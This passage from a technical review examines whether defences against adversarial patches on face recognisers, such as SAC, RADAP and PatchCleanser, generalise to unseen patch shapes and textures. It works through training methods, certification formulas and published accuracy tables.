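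Later work by another group supports this explanation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, retrained SAC's segmenter on better data and tested it on faces. It marked patches more accurately, but the completed squares covered eyes and noses, which hurt recognition under evasion attacks. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, saw the same excessive covering in a test on simulated vehicles. Both papers propose a rival defence and they share authors, so they are not two independent confirmations.

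Some of RADAP's figures fit this account less well. When RADAP replaced projected gradient descent with three other attack algorithms, SAC's accuracy on glasses rose from 30.76% to 42.82%, 42.40% and 53.98%, while its accuracy on stickers, respirators and rectangles changed by less than one percentage point. If SAC always hid the whole pattern along with most of the face, the choice of algorithm should hardly matter for glasses either. In some photographs, part of the pattern probably remained visible, or the segmenter marked different pixels and so different squares passed. SAC's accuracy on clean faces also varied between these tests, from 92.12% to 92.97%. The choice of attack cannot affect accuracy on clean faces, so some other setting may have differed too.

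A segmenter can also miss a patch because of its appearance, whatever its shape. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) tested SAC with FaceNet on LFW, a public set of face photographs. SAC raised accuracy from 56.3% to 77.3% against GDPA, an attack that generates patch patterns with a network, but only from 42.8% to 43.2% against RHDE, which chooses where to place an ordinary sticker. This may be because an ordinary sticker lacks the noisy texture of an optimised pattern. Yang and colleagues likewise found in their vehicle test that a retrained SAC detected noisy patches but missed one that looked like a mosaic.

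Both kinds of error also occur in object detection. In *PAD* (2024), SAC covered most of each printed patch in one collection of photographs, but also many areas outside the patches. On a second collection, it did no better than having no defence. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that SAC tended to produce small covers that overlapped closely with the patch. Excessive covering therefore depends on the patch, and the distance formula suggests that it should be worst for thin outlines and scattered pieces.

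Nobody has published what share of a patch on a face SAC leaves visible, or what share of the rest of the face it covers. Measuring both on the same photographs, before and after completion, would show how much of the loss on glasses comes from the segmenter and how much from the squares.

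## Does training on random shapes make a defence hold for shapes it has not seen?

RADAP, a face recognition defence by Liu, Shen and colleagues, trains on random blobs instead of squares or rectangles. In their own tests, it identified 91.39% of faces with adversarial glasses, a shape absent from its training, while SAC identified about 30%. Random shapes explain only a small part of this gain. A version whose segmenter was trained only on rectangles, but with extra weight on the patch's edges, did almost as well. The tests varied the patch's shape much more than its texture, so a patch with an unfamiliar texture might still escape detection.

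### How RADAP makes random blobs

The blobs come from a technique for training image classifiers on mixtures of two photographs. Earlier methods cut a rectangle out of one photograph and pasted it into the other. Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) argued in *FMix* that this limits the number of possible regions and puts a square edge into every training image, so they used irregular regions made from random noise instead.

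The method treats a grey image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to very fine ones. For an image *H* pixels high and *W* wide, the program draws a random complex number $Z_{ij}$ for each wave, with real and imaginary parts that follow a standard normal distribution. It divides each number by the wave's frequency $f_{ij}$ raised to a power *p*, which makes the fine waves faint. An inverse Fourier transform then adds the waves together, and the program rescales the real part of the result:

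$$G=\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\mathrm{Re}\big[\mathrm{IDFT}\big(Z_{ij}/f_{ij}^{\,p}\big)\big]\Big)$$

*G* looks like a picture of soft clouds. To turn it into a patch region, the program draws a share *λ* at random between two limits *a* and *b*, and keeps that share of the pixels, starting with the brightest:

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G_{ij}>t_\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \lambda\sim\mathcal{U}(a,b)$$

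Here $t_\lambda$ is the brightness of the pixel at rank *λHW*, counting down from the brightest. The share *λ* sets the area of the region, and the number of pieces and holes depends on where the clouds happen to lie.

The power *p* controls how smooth the outlines are. Harris and colleagues give an example in which *p* is 3, so a wave with twice the frequency is divided by a number eight times as large, and thin strands should be rare. A lower power would make the regions more ragged, with narrow parts more like an eyeglass frame. Liu, Shen and colleagues do not state the power they used, so it is hard to judge how much glasses differ from the training shapes.

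### Training the recogniser and the segmenter

RADAP uses the blobs twice. It first trains the recogniser on photographs with blobs cut out of them, a variant of Cutout called FCutout. Cutout removes rectangles, which Liu and colleagues considered too uniform to prepare a network for the range of shapes a patch might have. In this step, *λ* can take any value between 0 and 1, so the average blob hides half the photograph and one in ten hides more than 90% of it.

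In the second step, the program makes training images for the segmenter by attacking the recogniser from the first step. Each patch region is a new blob that covers between 2% and 30% of the photograph, or about 250 to 3,760 pixels of a 112 by 112 image. Projected gradient descent fills the blob with an evasion pattern. It runs for a random number of steps between 1 and 1,000, so the segmenter trains on patterns at different stages of development. With a step size of 0.007 and a cap of 0.3, the patterns in about 4% of the images stop before any colour value could have reached the cap.

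The segmenter is a U-Net, like SAC's. It learns to output a probability $P_{ij}$ that each pixel belongs to the patch. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy at every pixel, multiplied by a weight that is larger near the edge of the true patch region:

$$L=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta g_{ij}}\big[M_{ij}\log P_{ij}+(1-M_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij})\big]$$

The edge strength $g_{ij}$ comes from two Sobel filters, which are small grids of numbers that respond to changes from left to right and from top to bottom:

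$$g=\sqrt{(M\otimes S_x)^2+(M\otimes S_y)^2},\qquad S_x=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad S_y=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

⊗ is convolution, which slides the filter over the region and takes a weighted sum at each position. Well inside the patch, the positive and negative numbers cancel, so *g* is 0 and the weight is 1. At a straight vertical edge, one column of the filter falls on ones and the opposite column on zeros, so the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Liu and colleagues set *β* to 1, which gives a weight of $e^4$, or about 55. A diagonal edge has a strength of about 4.2 and a weight of about 70.

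These weights apply to the pixels on both sides of the edge. For a square patch of 30 by 30 pixels in a 112 by 112 photograph, 240 pixels have a raised weight. They make up less than 2% of the image but about half of the total weight. This assumes that the code uses the filter output unscaled, as the formula implies. If the code first rescaled the edge strength to a maximum of 1, an edge pixel would count only 2.7 times as much as an interior one.

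RADAP covers only the pixels that its segmenter marks, without completing them to squares as SAC does. The full defence also fills whole cells of a grid to counter attackers who know about the segmenter, but the results below come from the version without this step.

### Separating the cost of covering from the cost of missing

Against evasion attacks, RADAP identified 91.39% of faces with glasses, 92.55% with stickers, 87.46% with a respirator, 92.11% with random rectangles and 78.86% with random blobs. Its accuracy on clean faces was 94.00%, compared with 89.43% for an undefended recogniser. These figures are the same in the 2023 preprint and the 2025 journal version.

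The true-region ceiling separates the accuracy lost by hiding part of the face from the accuracy lost by marking the wrong pixels. It is the accuracy that the recogniser reaches when the defence is told exactly where the patch is and covers it. If *A* stands for accuracy, the total loss is

$$A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{defended}}=(A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{true region}})+(A_{\text{true region}}-A_{\text{defended}})$$

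The first bracket is the performance lost by covering the right pixels. The second is the performance lost through errors in marking those pixels, which include both leaving some of the pattern visible and covering parts of the face needlessly.

The table gives the ceilings for three versions of the MobileFaceNet recogniser, followed by the results of RADAP and SAC on the version trained with blobs cut out.

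| Patch region | Ceiling, ordinary training | Ceiling, Cutout | Ceiling, blobs cut out | RADAP, blobs cut out | SAC, blobs cut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 64.23% | 88.70% | 91.42% | 91.39% | 29.50% |
| Sticker | 82.96% | 90.83% | 92.56% | 92.55% | 92.49% |
| Respirator | 61.95% | 83.08% | 87.46% | 87.46% | 83.47% |
| Random rectangles | 79.27% | 90.82% | 92.12% | 92.11% | 90.17% |
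| Random blobs | 55.32% | 71.93% | 78.90% | 78.86% | 24.09% |

The recogniser trained on faces with blobs cut out identifies 94.09% of clean faces. On glasses patches, covering the true patch region lowers accuracy by 2.67 points, and RADAP's marking errors lower it by another 0.03. SAC uses the same recogniser and so has the same accuracy when the true region is covered, but its marking and completion lower accuracy by almost 62 points. In RADAP's tests, then, either the segmenter was close to perfect or its mistakes hardly affected recognition, and almost all of the loss came from covering part of the face.

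RADAP's accuracy is lowest on random blobs, even though they are the only family on which its segmenter trained. The ceiling for blobs is 78.90%, so the segmenter found them about as reliably as it found the other shapes, but the recogniser performed poorly on what was left of the face. The gap between accuracy and the ceiling is therefore a better measure of whether a segmenter generalises than a comparison of accuracy across shape families.

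On glasses-shaped patches, the ordinary recogniser loses 25 points even when the defence covers exactly the right pixels. Very little of this loss comes from missing information, because the recogniser trained on faces with blobs cut out receives the same uncovered pixels and loses fewer than 3 points. The ordinary recogniser loses more because it never learned to identify people from incomplete faces.

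Better marking raises the identification rate by about 60 percentage points, and better training of the recogniser raises it by about 26 to 28, whichever change comes first. SAC with an ordinary recogniser identifies 3.69% of the faces with glasses. Replacing SAC's marking with RADAP's raises this to 63.81%, and replacing the recogniser as well raises it to 91.39%. If the recogniser is replaced first, the rate rises to 29.50% and then to 91.39%.

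Most of the benefit for the recogniser comes from training on covered faces, whatever the shape of the covering. Training with Cutout's rectangles raises the ceiling for glasses by 24 points over ordinary training, and using blobs instead adds fewer than 3 more. Blob training gains 7 points over Cutout when the test patches are random blobs, but these belong to the same family of shapes used in training. The improvement over Cutout also cannot be attributed to shape alone, because the blobs range up to the whole image and Liu and colleagues do not give the size of the Cutout rectangles. If the rectangles were smaller, the recogniser trained on them had less exposure to heavily covered faces.

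With the Cutout recogniser, RADAP identified 90.85% of the faces with stickers, slightly more than the 90.83% from covering the true region, so "ceiling" is slightly too strong a term for the true-region figure. A segmenter that marks a few pixels too many or too few can help by chance. The true-region figure is an estimate of what perfect marking would achieve, and a better recogniser can raise it.

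Training might work better if the hidden areas were chosen less randomly. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) worked on a defence that classifies many copies of an image, each with two square covers. They found that classifiers trained with random Cutout still misidentified some objects that were only partly hidden. Their method tries each cover in a fixed set, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and then looks for the worst second cover to add to it. With nine covers, this takes 17 runs of the network instead of the 81 needed to check all pairs.

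On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the change raised the share of images guaranteed a correct answer from 58.1% to 62.3%. The guarantee holds for any square patch covering up to 3% of the image. The same idea might help RADAP with respirators and blobs, where covering the true region loses 7 and 15 points. But these experiments used ordinary objects and square covers, and a face can be harder to identify from a fragment than a dog or a car.

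### How much the random shapes contribute

Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the segmenter to find out what it gains from training on random blobs. Each version used either random rectangles or random blobs as training patches, and either the plain cross-entropy loss or the edge-weighted one. They paired all four with the recogniser trained on photographs with blobs cut out.

| Training patches and loss | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator | Random rectangles | Random blobs |
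|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles, plain | 78.55% | 92.53% | 86.47% | 92.11% | 65.87% |
| Rectangles, edge-weighted | 90.64% | 92.53% | 87.25% | 92.12% | 77.57% |
| Blobs, plain | 91.20% | 92.30% | 87.34% | 92.05% | 78.76% |
| Blobs, edge-weighted | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% | 92.11% | 78.86% |

The simple segmenter in the first row already beat SAC by 49 points on glasses, most likely because, unlike SAC, it does not expand the marked pixels into squares. Random shapes and edge weights together added only the other 13 points of RADAP's lead.

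The last 13 points also cannot be credited to random shapes alone, because either training on blobs or using the edge-weighted loss closes nearly the whole gap on its own. Switching from rectangles to blobs improves the result on glasses by 12.65 points with the plain loss, but by only 0.75 with the edge-weighted loss. Edge weighting improves it by 12.09 points for a segmenter trained on rectangles, but by only 0.19 for one trained on blobs.

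A plausible reason is that both changes teach the segmenter about edges. If a segmenter misses the outermost row of pixels on each side of a patch, about 10% of the pattern stays visible on a solid square of 40 by 40 pixels, but half stays visible on a frame strip 4 pixels wide. Training on solid rectangles with the plain loss does little to correct this, because edge pixels are a small part of each patch. The weights increase the loss from edge errors, and blobs have longer and more varied edges for their area. In the paper's example images, the segmenter trained on rectangles follows patch boundaries more closely when it uses the edge-weighted loss.

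On stickers, respirators and rectangles, the four versions differ by at most one point. The smallest differences in the table mean little, because with around 7,000 test photographs, a rate near 91% has a sampling error of about 0.7 points either way. Liu and colleagues also give a single figure for each version, and retraining the same segmenter from another random start could change the results by as much as the edge weights do for blobs.

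Liu and colleagues credit the diversity of the blobs with a significant improvement in generalisation. Their results support this for the plain loss, but with the edge-weighted loss they recommend, training on rectangles instead of blobs lowers the score by less than a point on glasses and by 1.3 points on blobs. The segmenter trained on rectangles with this loss is the best evidence in the paper for generalisation across shape families, because it comes within 1.4 points of the ceiling on both glasses and blobs without having been trained on either.

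### What the test attacks had in common with the training attacks

If training on rectangles is nearly enough to prepare a segmenter for eyeglass frames, a patch's outline may not be what makes it hard to detect. A U-Net can decide whether a pixel belongs to a patch largely from the colours around it, and an optimised pattern is noisier than skin whether it fills a box or a frame. A new shape filled with familiar noise would then be an easy test.

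In RADAP's main experiment, the test patches differed from the training patches mainly in outline, and the noise was very similar. Both sets of patterns came from the same evasion attack on a MobileFaceNet, with the same step size and cap by default. The test attack ran for 100 steps, well within the range used to train the segmenter.

Some of the paper's other tests vary the pattern. Three attack algorithms (Auto-PGD, TAP and RSTAM) changed RADAP's accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every region. On glasses, its accuracy was 91.66%, 89.96% and 90.90%. With three other recognisers, its accuracy on glasses stayed above 91%. The segmenter therefore did more than memorise the output of one algorithm attacking one network. However, all of these attacks use gradients to search for pixel-level noise, and the paper describes no change to the cap of 0.3.

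The cap could matter a good deal. RADAP's segmenter learned to find semi-transparent noise over skin. An opaque printed sticker might be easier to find, because it contrasts more with the face, or harder, because it looks unlike anything in the training set. SAC, which Liu, Levine and colleagues trained at a cap of 1, became weaker at lower caps, but RADAP would have to generalise from a lower cap to a cap of 1. Running the existing segmenter on patches with the same outlines and a cap of 1 would show whether it can, and would take little work.

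An attacker could also make the pattern less noisy on purpose. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that aims to make patches invisible to people, and tests it on ImageNet and the face recognition data set VGG Face. In the paper's examples, the classifier assigns the attacker's chosen label with more than 90% confidence. A segmenter that relies on conspicuous noise would have little to detect in such an image, but nobody appears to have tried this attack on RADAP.

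All of the attacks discussed here also optimise the pattern against the recogniser alone, not the segmenter, so any trace that reveals the patch remains. The results therefore apply to an attacker who does not know that the system looks for patches.

### A detector trained on random polygons

*A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023) also tests the idea of training on random shapes, but with a different kind of defence, one that rejects suspicious photographs. The defence divides each face into nine rectangular tiles and classifies each one as clean or attacked. The "random patches" in the title are these tiles, not adversarial patches. Two randomly chosen points set the dividing lines, so the tile sizes vary each time. If the network flags any tile, the system rejects the photograph.

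Random tiles are meant to make the detector harder to fool, since an attacker has to fool it on all nine tiles without knowing where their edges will be. During training, a tile counts as fully attacked when more than 800 of its pixels (about 1.6% of the original photograph) lie in the patch region. Tiles with fewer attacked pixels get a label between 0 and 1.

Xie and colleagues trained their detector on regions made by stacking random polygons and circles, then tested it on two unseen shapes, hats, which put the pattern on the forehead, and glasses. The detector rejected every attacked photograph in both face collections. It also rejected 4.37% of clean photographs from VGGFace and 0.20% from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

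The test was fairly small. Its VGGFace part had about 260 people, each with one hat attack and one glasses attack. The network missed none of these roughly 520 attacks, so the true miss rate on such attacks is probably below 0.6%. Unlike RADAP's attacks, these could use the full range of colours, with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to detect opaque patches in shapes it has not seen.

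The experiment has no comparison detector, so it does not show that training on random shapes is why the detector caught every hat and every pair of glasses. A detector trained only on rectangles might have caught them all too. The paper's other results make this quite likely. When Xie and colleagues trained on hats and glasses and tested on the same accessories, a plain detector that looked at the whole photograph missed at most 0.19% of the attacks. When attacks are this easy to detect, the test cannot show whether a different training method works better.

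The whole-image detector was trained on attacks against one large ArcFace network. When the attacks targeted a MobileFaceNet instead, it missed 16.16% of the hats, although they had the same shape as before. The versions that used tiles missed none. The whole-image detector therefore had trouble with an unfamiliar pattern inside a familiar outline, which fits the suspicion that texture matters more than shape.

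When the attacker had a copy of the detector and optimised the pattern against it as well, 59.13% of the hats and 36.50% of the glasses evaded it, even with random tiles. Rejection also gives weaker protection than RADAP. It can stop an impersonator at a door, but when a camera is used to find a wanted person, it reveals only that someone is wearing an adversarial pattern, not who they are.

### Tests by other groups since 2025

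No independent test of RADAP on unseen shapes seems to have appeared since its journal version was published in 2025, so the evidence that it generalises across patch shapes on faces still comes entirely from its designers. Wang and colleagues describe its use of Fourier blobs in their 2024 survey but do not replicate its results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared eleven defences under the same tests in 2025, but on object detectors rather than face recognisers.

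The closest recent experiment tested patch detection in general photographs. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied each of ten existing adversarial patches to images from ImageNet and COCO. They trained detectors on clean images and images with a single patch, then tested them on the same patch or on the other nine. The detectors used a standard network to extract features and a simpler classifier, such as a random forest, to decide whether an image contained a patch.

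When the patch was the same in training and testing, features from VGG16, a convolutional network, worked best on average. With the AdaBoost classifier, they gave 99% or 100% accuracy for all ten patches on COCO. Features from a Vision Transformer, a network that compares distant parts of an image directly, generalised better to new patches. A designer who needs a defence against new patches would therefore have chosen the wrong features by testing only on familiar ones.

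The ten patches differ mainly in visual style, so the experiment is closer to the missing test of RADAP on new textures than to a test on new shapes. A similar experiment on faces could train RADAP's segmenter on one kind of pattern and test it on printed stickers, smooth patterns and nearly invisible ones, all within the same eyeglass frame. The true-region ceiling would be the same for every pattern because the cover would hide the same pixels, so any difference in accuracy would come from the segmenter.

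## What does a certified defence guarantee when the patch shape is unknown?

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain photographs, no pattern inside a permitted patch region can change the answer. A segmenter can only cover a patch it recognises, so it may miss one with an unfamiliar texture, but a certified defence does not need to recognise the patch. The proof holds for any colours and any attacker goal, but only for patch regions the designer allowed for in advance. In RADAP's tests, a certified defence called PatchCleanser identified 63% of faces with adversarial stickers, but only 5% with glasses and fewer than 1% with a respirator.

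### How PatchCleanser works

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, designed the defence for image classifiers of any kind and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. It relies on a fixed set of covers spread over the image. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of patch regions the attacker may use and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of covers, each a binary map with a 1 at every pixel it hides. The covers must satisfy

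$$\forall M\in\mathcal{R}\ \ \exists C\in\mathcal{C}:\quad M\odot C=M$$

This means that at least one cover completely hides any permitted patch. The defence does not know which one, so it tries them all:

1. Place each cover on the photograph in turn and record the name the recogniser gives. If all the names agree, return that name.
2. If they disagree, take each cover that gave a minority name, leave it in place, and add every cover in the set as a second one. If all these two-cover images give the same name, return it.
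3. If no minority name passes this check, return the most common name from step 1.

The second round tests whether the first cover hid the patch. If it did, the rest of the face is ordinary, and hiding another piece should not change the predicted name. If the patch is still visible, one of the second covers will hide it, and the name will probably change.

To find out whether a photograph is certified, the designer takes the clean version, with known identity *y*, and checks every pair of covers:

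$$S\big(x\odot(1-C_1)\odot(1-C_2)\big)=y\qquad\text{for all } C_1,C_2\in\mathcal{C}$$

If the recogniser is right every time, PatchCleanser returns the right name whatever the attacker puts in a permitted region. The names in step 1 cannot all be wrong, because one cover hides the patch and the recogniser is right about what remains. A wrong minority name cannot pass step 2, because one of the second covers hides the patch and restores the right name. A wrong majority name cannot be returned in step 3, because the cover that hides the patch gives the right name as a minority name, which passes step 2 and is returned first.

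The certificate holds for any patch colours, because every step of the argument depends on an image in which the patch is hidden. It therefore doesn't depend on the attack algorithm, the cap on colour change or which wrong name the attacker wants. This means it covers both evasion and impersonation. SAC's completion step, by contrast, guarantees only that the patch is covered.

If no cover hides the whole patch, the proof fails at step 1. Every covered image may still show part of the pattern, and the model may give them all the same wrong name. The defence might still work on some faces, but without a guarantee. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines the defence.

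### Glasses and stickers on a small face

For a patch *p* pixels wide in an image *n* pixels wide, with *k* cover positions along that side, Xiang and colleagues calculate the step *s* between covers and the cover width *m* as

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

Neighbouring covers then overlap by *p* − 1 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one fits inside the next. The cover's height is calculated the same way. By default, PatchCleanser uses six positions in each direction, for a total of 36 covers.

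The table applies the formula to a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels. The patch dimensions are illustrative and are not taken from RADAP. The glasses are the 80 by 30 pixel frame from the earlier example. The stickers are three 20 by 20 pixel squares, one on each cheek and one on the forehead, and the defence treats them as a single patch.

| Patch | Area of the patch | Smallest rectangle around it | One cover | Most that two covers hide |
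|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 16 × 16 | 256 pixels (2.0%) | 256 pixels (2.0%) | 32 × 32 (8.2%) | 16.3% |
| Eyeglass frame | 815 pixels (6.5%) | 2,400 pixels (19.1%) | 85 × 43 (29.1%) | 58.3% |
| Three stickers | 1,200 pixels (9.6%) | 4,550 pixels (36.3%) | 77 × 72 (44.2%) | 77.7% |

A patch's area is not enough to determine what size of cover it needs. A designer who knew only that the patch filled 6.5% of the image might prepare for a 29-pixel square, which has about the same area as the frame. The formula would then give covers of 42 by 42 pixels. Each cover would have more than twice the frame's area but would be too narrow to hide the whole frame.

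With covers of the right size, the guarantee applies again, but fewer faces may qualify for it. A face qualifies against the frame only if the recogniser still names the person correctly when two covers hide 58% of the photograph. One pair of covers hides both the eyes and the mouth.

Separate covers would suit the stickers better than one large rectangle. For *K* patches, PatchCleanser applies every combination of *K* covers, and to certify an image it checks the recogniser under every combination of 2*K*. Covers for a 20-pixel sticker measure 35 by 35 pixels, so three of them hide at most 29% of the image, but the six needed for certification can hide well over half. With 36 covers to choose from, the number of combinations to check rises from 666 for one patch to 66,711 for two and about 2.4 million for three. The designer must also know the largest number of patches an attacker might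 use.

The covers do not have to be rectangles. A cover shaped like a slightly thickened eyeglass frame would hide real frames while leaving most of the face visible, but it would offer no guarantee against stickers. A designer could add covers for stickers and respirators to the same set. Every pair of covers would then have to pass, including the glasses cover with the respirator cover, so each new shape makes certification harder for the shapes already in the set.

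### PatchCleanser's scores on faces

The following figures, from RADAP's preprint, show robust accuracy against evasion. The first column of figures is for projected gradient descent on MobileFaceNet. Under that attack, an undefended recogniser identifies at most about 14% of the faces for any of the five regions. PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean faces was 92.70%, close to the 92.97% of the recogniser trained with Cutout, so Liu and colleagues probably paired PatchCleanser with that recogniser.

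| Patch region | PatchCleanser | PatchCleanser, three other recognisers | PatchCleanser, three other attack algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 63.21% | 68.04–73.89% | 63.72–66.96% |
| Random rectangles | 49.30% | 37.68–56.88% | 50.88–58.13% |
| Random blobs | 12.10% | 10.26–14.14% | 13.74–19.81% |
| Glasses | 5.18% | 0.37–2.08% | 12.02–37.21% |
| Respirator | 0.44% | 0.00–0.64% | 0.67–9.06% |

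These results come from particular attacks, so they give only an upper limit on certified accuracy. No permitted attack can succeed on a certified face, so the share of faces certified cannot exceed the share that survived the attacks. In this set-up, PatchCleanser can have certified at most 5.18% of faces against glasses and 0.44% against the respirator.

The preprint does not give the size or number of the covers, or the pixel dimensions of the test patches. Readers cannot infer them from the high accuracy on clean faces, because accuracy can stay high even when the defence is prepared for a large patch. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser classified more than 80% of clean images correctly when prepared for a square patch half as wide and half as tall as the image.

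The scores were most likely low because the glasses and respirator were too large for any cover to hide. With covers of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, most of the frame would stay visible in every covered image. The guarantee would not apply, so the low scores could not contradict it. Liu and colleagues say that PatchCleanser defends well against small patches but struggles with larger ones.

The covers may instead have been large enough to hide the patch, but the recogniser may have failed when two of them hid too much of the face. PatchCleanser would then find the right name in the first round, reject it in the second, and return the wrong majority name. This would not contradict the theorem either, because those faces would never have met the condition for certification. Larger covers would fix the problem of covers too small for the patch, but would make this failure more likely because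 they hide more of the face.

Training on covered images might help with the second problem. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of images for two ordinarily trained networks, and 53.5% and 60.0% after training on covered images. Before that training, it did slightly worse against real adversarial patches than no defence, because the networks misread the covered signs. Each network was trained only once, but gains of more than 50 percentage points are unlikely to be chance. The gain for RADAP's faces might be smaller, because the Cutout recogniser was already trained on faces with missing rectangles.

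### Certified accuracy for larger, multiple and differently shaped patches

Certified accuracy means little unless the assumed patch is stated. The figures below are for Vision Transformers classifying ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The last two rows come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which uses PatchCleanser's condition for two patches for one of its certificates.

| Source | Patch assumed | Certified accuracy |
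|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | one square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| Xiang and colleagues | one square, 2% | 62.1% |
| Xiang and colleagues | one square, 8% | 46.1% |
| Xiang and colleagues | one square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Xiang and colleagues | any one rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Xiang and colleagues | two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | two squares, 0.5% each | 38.7% |
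| Zhou and colleagues | two squares, 2% each | 15.6% |

The closest result to a guarantee for an unknown shape applies to any rectangle that covers at most 1% of the image. There are thousands of these, from a line one pixel wide to a 22-pixel square. Xiang and colleagues showed that each fits inside at least one of six larger rectangles, and used covers for those six. On the same 500 test images, the defence certified 68.2% against a 1% square, so allowing for any rectangle lowered that share by 18 points. The guarantee also applies to an irregular patch that fits inside one of the permitted rectangles. The eyeglass frame in the example does not fit, because the rectangle around it fills 19% of the image.

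An unknown size is easier to handle, since the designer can deliberately overestimate it. When Xiang and colleagues overestimated a patch's area by up to four times, accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but certified accuracy gradually fell. Large patches are also a problem for newer methods. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, and its certified precision falls to almost zero when the patch covers 32% of the image.

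A patch split into separate pieces can prevent certification even when each piece is small. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, nor a rival method certified any image against two squares of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. A 48 by 48 square covers 4.6% of the image, while the three FACESEC stickers average almost 7% each. These figures do not carry over directly to faces, because naming one of 1,000 kinds of object when several covers hide parts of the image may be harder or easier than naming one of 100 people.

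*MRCert* was designed for a different problem, which is whether a checkpoint operator can trust the name given to a photograph that has just arrived. PatchCleanser's certificate doesn't answer this because it applies to clean test photographs with known identities. Its check can run without the true identity, but Zhou and colleagues prove that a photograph always fails the check if a patch has changed the recogniser's answer, even when PatchCleanser recovers the right name. *MRCert* can certify some of these photographs by testing up to four covers at once.

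Some certified defences guarantee only a warning, which is easier because the system does not have to recover the right name. In the simplest version, the system warns if any single cover changes the answer. A clean photograph is certified if the recogniser gives the right answer under each cover alone. For the eyeglass frame, the recogniser would therefore have to be right with 29% of the image hidden instead of 58%.

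HiCert, a more elaborate version from Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*), also uses the recogniser's confidence. On ImageNet with a 2% square patch, it reached a certified accuracy of 82.0%, but it also raised a warning on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier had identified correctly. A lower confidence threshold cut these false alarms to 25.6% and certified accuracy to 77.9%. At an entry gate, even the lower false alarm rate would stop about a quarter of honest visitors, and a guard would need to check them. Preparing HiCert for two patches, or for one rectangle of any proportions, changed certified accuracy by no more than 2%.

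The HiCert paper mentions face recognition at checkpoints as a possible use, but its experiments are on ordinary objects and traffic signs. Wang and colleagues' survey of attacks on face recognition describes PatchCleanser but gives no certified accuracy for faces, and there seems to be no published figure. Obtaining one would take fairly little computation, because certification needs only clean photographs. With 36 covers and about 7,000 test faces, it would take at most 4.7 million runs of a compact network such as MobileFaceNet. Repeating the calculation with covers sized for glasses, stickers and a respirator would show how many faces PatchCleanser could protect against each.

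## Do defences that do not rely on patch shape generalise better?

Some defences ignore a patch's shape and target properties of its pattern, such as abrupt colour changes or a poor fit with the rest of the picture, so they need no training shapes or list of permitted regions. Their results on faces still vary widely with the patch's shape. In RADAP's 2023 tests, a smoothing defence identified 61% of faces with stickers but only 13% with a respirator. Most of these defences also depend on the pattern's texture, and several fail against an ordinary-looking sticker.

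### Smoothing and compression

An optimised pattern tends to change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), or LGS, uses this to find it. For an image with brightness $x_{ij}$ in row *i* and column *j*, a simple measure of how steeply the brightness changes is

$$g_{ij}=\sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{ij})^2+(x_{i,j+1}-x_{ij})^2}$$

This gradient measures the difference between neighbouring pixels and is unrelated to the loss gradient that an attacker follows. LGS treats a region with many steep changes as noise and weakens it before the image reaches the recogniser. Under RADAP's cap of 0.3, two neighbouring pixels on evenly coloured skin can differ by 0.6, which stands out clearly. But eyelashes and hairlines also have sharp edges, so smoothing can distort a face with no patch. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the original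 tests of LGS used ImageNet photographs.

JPEG compression is cruder, because it does not look for a patch at all. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, 196 of them in a 112 by 112 photograph, and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves. It then rounds the strength $C_{uv}$ of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step $Q_{uv}$:

$$\hat C_{uv}=Q_{uv}\cdot\mathrm{round}\big(C_{uv}/Q_{uv}\big)$$

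With a step of 40, a strength of 130 rounds to 120, but a strength of 15 rounds to 0 and the wave disappears. The steps are usually larger for fine waves, so compression works as a defence if the adversarial pattern depends on fine detail.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods in RADAP on a closed-set MobileFaceNet, against evasion attacks that used projected gradient descent. The last column gives the true-region ceiling for an ordinarily trained recogniser. They probably tested LGS and JPEG on that recogniser too, since the accuracy of both on clean faces is just below its 89.43%.

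| Patch region | No defence | JPEG | LGS | True region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean faces) | 89.43% | 88.57% | 87.59% | 89.43% |
| Sticker | 0.04% | 32.44% | 60.75% | 82.96% |
| Random rectangles | 14.12% | 39.90% | 54.90% | 79.27% |
| Glasses | 0.00% | 29.96% | 47.26% | 64.23% |
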